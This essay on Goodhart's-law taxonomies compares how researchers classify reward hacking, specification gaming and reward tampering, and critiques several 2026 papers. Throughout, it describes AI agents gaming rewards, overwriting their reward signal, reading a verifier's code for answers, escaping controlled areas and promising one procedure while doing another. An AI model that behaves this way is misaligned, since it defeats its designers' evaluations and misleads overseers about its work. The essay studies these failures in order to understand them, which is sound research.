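A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang is an example of this. They drew 100,000 versions of a recommendation algorithm and compared them by estimated user satisfaction. The estimate understated how strongly past recommendations shift what users say they want. The version with the highest estimate, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while another version had a true score of 56,539. Choosing among finished algorithms involves no intervention, so the failure is not causal by Garrabrant's test, even though each algorithm works by changing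 its users.

In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* (2025), written for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz assigns the labels differently again. In his diagram, an intervention affects a target, which in turn affects a measure. Regressional Goodhart occurs when the intervention also affects the measure directly, bypassing the target. Krakovna and Kumar draw tampering almost exactly this way, but they call it causal.

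Mateusz attributes all Goodhart problems to misunderstood causal relationships, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant hold that causal Goodhart effects can occur even when the regulator understands the system. In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent may understand the reward settings perfectly while the designer failed to foresee how it would use them. Whether there was a misunderstanding depends on which of the two counts as the regulator.

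### Causal or adversarial?

In a footnote, Manheim and Garrabrant say that the teacher who changes grades is a causal case only if the teacher is the regulator. If, for example, a school authority judges teachers by their students' grades, the authority is the regulator and the teacher is an agent responding to its incentives, which makes the case adversarial.

By this standard, the designer of an AI system looks like the regulator, having chosen U to represent the U* they want. The AI is then an agent, and tampering belongs in the adversarial category. Krakovna and Kumar classify tampering as causal Goodhart instead because their definition of that category refers to the agent's intervention and does not mention a regulator.

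The closest match in the 2018 paper is the cobra effect, in which a regulator uses an incentive to tie an agent's goal to a metric. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, about British authorities in colonial India who paid for dead cobras. Some people bred cobras to collect the reward, and the number of cobras ended up higher than before. In the normal form of the effect, the agent raises the metric through a cause that the regulator had overlooked or assumed to be constant.

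Tampering in Rocks and Diamonds fits this description. The reward gives the agent its goal, and the settings a and b are causes that the designer treated as constant. Manheim and Garrabrant draw the normal cobra effect as Goal → Metric ← Y, which matches Krakovna and Kumar's U* → U ← W. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss the effect under adversarial Goodhart but describe it as "a form of causal Goodhart using metric manipulation", so both labels apply.

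They also describe a non-causal cobra effect, in which the agent responds to the incentive by selecting for the metric, producing an extremal or regressional effect. The boat race seems to be an example. If the AI is an agent, both specification gaming and tampering are cobra effects, but gaming is the non-causal form and tampering is the normal form.

Krakovna and Kumar say adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that has a different goal W and exploits U to pursue it. This resembles what Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial misalignment, where the agent has its own goal and acts knowing that the regulator will select on U. A deceptively aligned model fits this definition, but an agent that wants only the reward it was given does not. The disagreement over tampering is therefore largely about definitions.

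*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* takes the broader view. It suggests defining wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal, as adversarial Goodhart where deceiving the principal is easier than achieving the goal. It compares this with executives at the mortgage company Fannie Mae who inflated earnings statements because their bonuses depended on reported earnings, but leaves open whether the two cases belong in the same category.

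Krakovna later recalled first thinking of adversarial Goodhart as an emergent problem, but in the essay it can occur at any level down to the implementation. The revised view fits the 2018 paper, in which a hostile agent can create extremal effects, worsen regressional ones or intervene causally.

It also helps with another complaint in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, that the adversarial category is too broad and refers to agents while the others are mostly statistical. Manheim conceded in reply that this category was less clear than the rest and needed more work. His follow-up, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, had set it aside for separate treatment. He added that failures involving several agents are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On that view, an effect can be both adversarial and extremal, because "adversarial" refers to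 who caused the failure and "extremal" to how the proxy failed.

### Outer and inner alignment

Evan Hubinger, the first author of the paper on mesa-optimisers, welcomed the essay in a comment and proposed another match. Outer alignment is the problem of giving the training process an objective that fits what people want. Inner alignment is the problem of making a trained mesa-optimiser pursue that objective. Hubinger matched outer alignment to the gap between the ideal and design specifications, and inner alignment to the gap between the design and revealed specifications. He qualified the second match because that gap also includes problems that do not involve mesa-optimisers.

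Krakovna agreed about inner alignment but not about outer alignment, because of tampering. In the essay, tampering is an emergent problem, which places it after the design specification. Krakovna regarded it as an outer alignment problem, since it comes from flaws in how the training objective is implemented. Even if a designer stated the right objective and the trained agent faithfully pursued the implemented one, the agent might still overwrite its reward.

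If Krakovna is right, outer alignment problems arise between the ideal specification and the implementation, and inner alignment problems arise between the implementation and the revealed behaviour. This agrees with the essay's updated placement of mesa-optimisers. The division between design and emergent problems would then differ from the one between outer and inner alignment, because tampering is both an emergent problem and an outer alignment problem.

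The same issue came up in 2020 in the comments on the specification gaming post by Krakovna and colleagues. A reader asked why anyone would need to worry about tampering if the reward function faithfully captured the human concept of the task. The reply was that designers would still have to implement that function under correct assumptions about the environment and stop the agent from interfering with it. In that reply, both tasks belong to the implementation level, which makes the level broader than in the 2019 mapping, where the gap between design and implementation contains only tampering.

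## Did linking the problems to existing concepts help research?

The essay connects its two classifications by a method that could be tried on other pairs. Krakovna and Kumar do not list the steps, but their argument runs in this order:

1. Take two existing classifications of overlapping problems. One sorts specification problems by where the description of the objective goes wrong, and the other sorts proxies by how they fail.
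2. Find the variables they share. Both compare what the designer wants with something that stands in for it, so the ideal specification can play the role of U* and the design specification the role of U.
3. State the simplest correspondence. Design problems are regressional or extremal, and emergent problems are causal.
4. Add distinctions where that correspondence is too coarse, in this case the model and implementation specifications.
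5. Check the result against a third framework, Demski's distinction between selection and control.
6. Publish the matches that remain doubtful and ask readers for corrections.

The fifth step is a weaker check than it looks because the definitions of the Goodhart variants already separate selection from intervention, so some agreement with Demski's distinction was inevitable.

Krakovna and Kumar aimed to find solutions for whole classes of problems, so that a researcher who recognises a new failure as extremal Goodhart can start with the remedies for that class. Quantilisation, part of Garrabrant's general advice, does carry over to specification gaming and side effects. But the essay groups existing remedies and proposes no new ones.

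### What the exercise clarified

Krakovna later reviewed the essay in a comment and still endorsed the mapping. Writing the essay had clarified the concepts in both classifications, and the parts that were hard to match were usually those that confused Krakovna most. For example, Krakovna had at first misplaced adversarial Goodhart among the emergent problems.

This is one author's testimony, but it is plausible, because anyone who matches two classifications has to decide exactly where each concept belongs, which is impossible if the concept is vague. The method doesn't catch every confusion, since the essay's list of doubts leaves out the unclear border between extremal and causal effects.

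The mapping also gave the Goodhart classification an AI example of causal Goodhart, reward tampering. Garrabrant had been unable to find one, and explained in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that most AI did not act in environments where causal Goodhart would be a problem. For instance, choosing an algorithm by its test results does not change how well it performs. He thought that even his human examples, such as eating caviar to become rich, sounded silly.

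Garrabrant may have missed tampering because he pictured the mistake being made by the one who acts on it. In his caviar example, the person who eats the caviar is disappointed. In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent gets the reward it is after and the designer is disappointed, so a search for AI systems that confuse correlation with causation would miss this case.

Before the essay, Manheim had argued in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* that causal mistakes by AI agents are a harder problem than people normally appreciate. The essay added a link between causal Goodhart and a class of failures that researchers were already studying.

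A more recent vocabulary has a similar benefit. People complain that AI systems for automated research lack taste. In *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, Akhbari (2026) separates this complaint into two faults. A system may rarely propose anything novel, which calls for better proposals, or its evaluator may give high scores to poor work, which calls for a better evaluator. Akhbari also describes ten existing systems in the new terms and calls the result "a descriptive map, not a validated measurement", which is also true of Krakovna and Kumar's table.

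### Reception and later use

Hubinger wrote that frameworks like this help people connect their research and make the field more cohesive. Another commenter had thought the essay was great when it came out and still did.

The essay did less well in a vote on LessWrong, a discussion forum that shares many posts with the Alignment Forum, where 88 voters evaluated 116 posts from 2019. Among the site's more established voters, it tied for 76th place. Two of the works it drew on ranked far higher, with *Risks from Learned Optimization* coming second and *Selection vs Control* tying for 11th.

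The vote is weak evidence of the essay's value to AI safety, because technical posts competed with book reviews and essays about society. One commenter considered *Thoughts on Human Models*, which tied with the essay, one of the five or so most important posts on the site in five years for people working on AI safety.

Krakovna was more concerned that few people had proposed other ways to match the concepts. She took this as evidence that connecting different maps of safety problems is less valuable than it had seemed.

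That inference is reasonable but not strong, because few readers knew both classifications well enough to propose a different match, and those who agreed had little reason to comment. Given the essay's aim, a better test is whether later researchers used the matches to choose or find solutions.

There are some signs that people on the forums used the classification. The essay's page lists 18 links to it from 2019 to 2023, or 15 if cross-posted items count once. They come from a research agenda, an introductory text on reward misspecification and a post about reducing Goodhart effects, but also from a grant report, a job advertisement and the results of the vote, among others. One is from a May 2023 comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, apparently the one suggesting that designers choose a model specification with light-tailed error. If so, the commenter used the model specification,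 a level the essay had introduced, to draw a practical conclusion from newer mathematics.

Academic papers have used the Goodhart variants and the collected examples of specification gaming more than the mapping between them. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the four variants and separately mentions Krakovna's spreadsheet of gaming examples. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) also treats the variants and the examples as separate pieces of work. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites Manheim and Garrabrant's paper and the 2020 article on specification gaming by Krakovna and colleagues, but not the 2019 essay. None of the three papers needed the mapping to use the work it connects, though three is a small sample and people can absorb an idea without citing it.

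### Do researchers apply the labels consistently?

A class of problems can share a remedy only if people agree on which problems belong to it. Manheim and Garrabrant wrote their paper partly because the terminology for these failures was ambiguous. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* later proposed testing the four variants by collecting many examples from AI and human institutions and sorting them. Two papers from 2026 do this on a small scale by applying the labels to new cases.

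In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) discuss AI agents that cheat on command-line tasks, where a program called a verifier checks the work. They argue that each of Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants implies a different mitigation strategy, which is close to what Krakovna and Kumar had hoped for.

But some of their labels differ from the 2019 ones. They use "causal Goodhart" for an agent that satisfies the letter of a specification while violating its intent. That is nearly the definition of specification gaming, which Krakovna and Kumar class as extremal. The choice of label affects the remedy. A developer using the extremal label would make the agent take the specification less literally, while one using the causal label would cut off the agent's influence on how its score arises. Cutting off that influence would not help against a loophole in the specification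 itself, because the agent exploits the rule as written.

Their adversarial category is also broader, covering any optimiser that actively exploits the gap between proxy and objective, such as an agent that reads the verifier's source code to find the expected outputs. Krakovna and Kumar reserve the term for an agent with a different goal. Under the broader definition, the boat that circles for points might be adversarial too.

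*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) describes AI assistants that promise to open files one at a time and then process them in a single batch. Shin blames this partly on training that rewards what the assistant writes, not what it does, and calls that regressional Goodhart. But in Krakovna and Kumar's 2019 mapping, a proxy that leaves out something the designer cares about is extremal Goodhart, as in the vase example.

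The same mapping can also support Shin's label, regressional. If the chosen formalism covers only text, even the best reward function within it cannot account for how the assistant handled the files. The fault then lies between the ideal and model specifications, which makes it regressional. Krakovna and Kumar sort problems by both the level at which they arise and the shape of the proxy, and here the two criteria lead to different labels.

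| Case | Source | Label in 2026 | Label under the 2019 mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow code that passes the verifier | Belenky and colleagues | Extremal | Extremal |
| Fast code that is hard to maintain | Belenky and colleagues | Regressional | Extremal |
| Meeting the letter of a specification but not its intent | Belenky and colleagues | Causal | Extremal |
| Reading the verifier's code for the answers | Belenky and colleagues | Adversarial | Probably extremal, unless the agent has another goal |
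| Promising one procedure and following another | Shin | Regressional | Extremal or regressional |

The 2019 labels in the table come from applying Krakovna and Kumar's definitions to cases they never discussed, so others might fill in the last column differently. The 2026 labels are brief remarks in papers about other subjects, and Belenky and colleagues leave the labelling of individual cases to future work. Several people working from the same written definitions might agree more often. For now, a researcher who looks up a problem's label to find a remedy could get different advice from different papers.

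### Choosing the category by the fix

Dharna and colleagues, including Krakovna, divide reward hacking differently in their 2026 collection of anecdotes. In one category the reward signal is flawed, and in the other the environment lets the agent bypass the task. The first usually requires changing the reward, and the second changing the environment.

A project on the strategy game StarCraft II supplied examples of a flaw in the reward and a flaw in the environment. Researchers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that regenerate. The agents exploited this reward by letting the shields recover so that they could damage them again. In another experiment, the agents learned to run outside the area where the researchers' software controlled them, and the game's built-in AI took over the fighting. Dharna and colleagues classify this case as a flaw in the environment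 because the researchers responded by changing the code for the boundary. They add that it would have counted as a flaw in the reward if the researchers had penalised the agents for the handover instead.

A hide-and-seek experiment could also have gone in either category. The playing area had no edges, so the hiding team picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers added both boundaries and a penalty for leaving the area.

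Some failures have even more possible fixes. An agent playing Pokémon Red earned reward for seeing new screens, so it stopped to watch animated water and flowers instead of exploring. The behaviour depended on a reward for novelty, an environment with random animations and an agent that saw individual pixels, and changing any of the three could have ended it. The developer raised the threshold for what counted as new.

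Dharna and colleagues conclude that the boundary between their categories is necessarily fuzzy, because the reward and the environment together specify the task. Such cases are also hard to classify under the 2019 mapping. The StarCraft handover resembles tampering because the built-in AI is a separate cause of winning, but it also resembles specification gaming because the scoring rule stays the same.

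Krakovna and Kumar wanted the class of a problem to point to its solution, whereas the 2026 collection classifies borderline cases by how they were solved. This makes past cases easier to classify, since anyone can look up what the researchers changed, but a developer with a new problem cannot use it to work out which change to make.

### Borrowing a theory instead of labels

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, also connect AI failures to an older idea, but they borrow its mathematical model as well as its vocabulary. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that workers with several tasks shift their effort towards the ones that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang replace the worker with an AI agent and the pay scheme with the agent's evaluation system.

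Their main result rests on four axioms. The quality of the agent's work has at least two dimensions, the evaluation covers only some of them, the agent responds to the evaluation, and its total effort is limited. They also assume that extra effort brings diminishing returns, and that the agent behaves as if it maximised a weighted sum of the quality dimensions. The weight on each dimension is

λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)w if not,

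where w is the weight the designer gives it, r is the weight the evaluation gives it, and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour.

The main proposition is that the agent never puts more effort into an unevaluated dimension than is best for the designer. It puts in strictly less whenever both its allocation and the best one give that dimension some effort. The true value U* is therefore lower than the same total effort could achieve. Much of this follows directly from the assumed weights, which already favour the evaluated dimensions.

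As an invented example, suppose a report's polish and accuracy matter equally, but the evaluation covers only polish. Let w = r = 1 and λ = 0.5, and let each quality equal the square root of the effort spent on it. The weights are then 1 for polish and 0.5 for accuracy, so the agent spends 80 per cent of its effort on polish instead of the optimal 50. The true value is about 5 per cent below the best possible. With λ = 0.9, the loss is about 23 per cent. Under the proposition, some loss is inevitable, but it need not be large.

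Wang and Huang credit the qualitative result to Holmström and Milgrom. They mainly add an index for each dimension, the agent's weight divided by the designer's. Developers can often inspect a reward model directly, so they could estimate the index before deployment and see which qualities the agent is likely to neglect.

An evaluated dimension can get too little effort even when its index is above 1, because the dimensions compete for one budget. The claim that such a dimension always gets too much effort if all dimensions respond to effort in the same way is therefore wrong as stated. Suppose three dimensions matter equally, with agent weights of 5, 1.5 and 0.5. Under the same square-root rule, the second has an index of 1.5 but gets only 8 per cent of the effort, when the best share is a third.

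Wang and Huang's second proposition concerns agents with many tools. They assume, as a fifth axiom, that each tool adds a dimension of quality and that a fixed fraction of tool pairs each add another. The number of dimensions then grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than that, the share of dimensions it covers falls towards zero. They conclude that reward hacking gets worse without limit.

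It follows that the share falls, but not that the harm grows. The table is based on the assumptions that every pair of tools adds a dimension and that the evaluation covers five dimensions per tool. The other values are the same as in the report example.

| Tools | Dimensions | Evaluated | Share evaluated | Loss of true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 50 | 91% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 210 | 100 | 48% | 5.3% |
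| 100 | 5,050 | 500 | 10% | 3.5% |

As the evaluation covers fewer dimensions, the loss rises and then falls. It falls because the agent has few places to divert its effort to when the evaluation covers very little, and it divides the rest of its effort in the proportions the designer wants. The loss could keep growing under the further assumption that the evaluation puts ever more weight on the few dimensions it covers.

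Anyone can find these errors with a little arithmetic, because the model's inferences are explicit. There is no similar way to check whether a loophole is extremal or causal until people agree on the definitions. Being able to check claims this way is the main advantage of borrowing a theory, but it requires stronger assumptions.

Wang and Huang also use the model to ask when an agent would move from gaming an evaluation to undermining it, for example by producing work that is harder to assess. They conjecture that undermining the evaluation starts to benefit the agent above some level of capability, and that beyond this level a more capable agent may leave the designer worse off. Krakovna and Kumar separate gaming from tampering but do not say when an agent would switch. Wang and Huang only partially prove the conjecture and report no experiments. They propose testing the claim about tools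 by giving the same AI model different numbers of tools and measuring the qualities that its evaluation leaves out.
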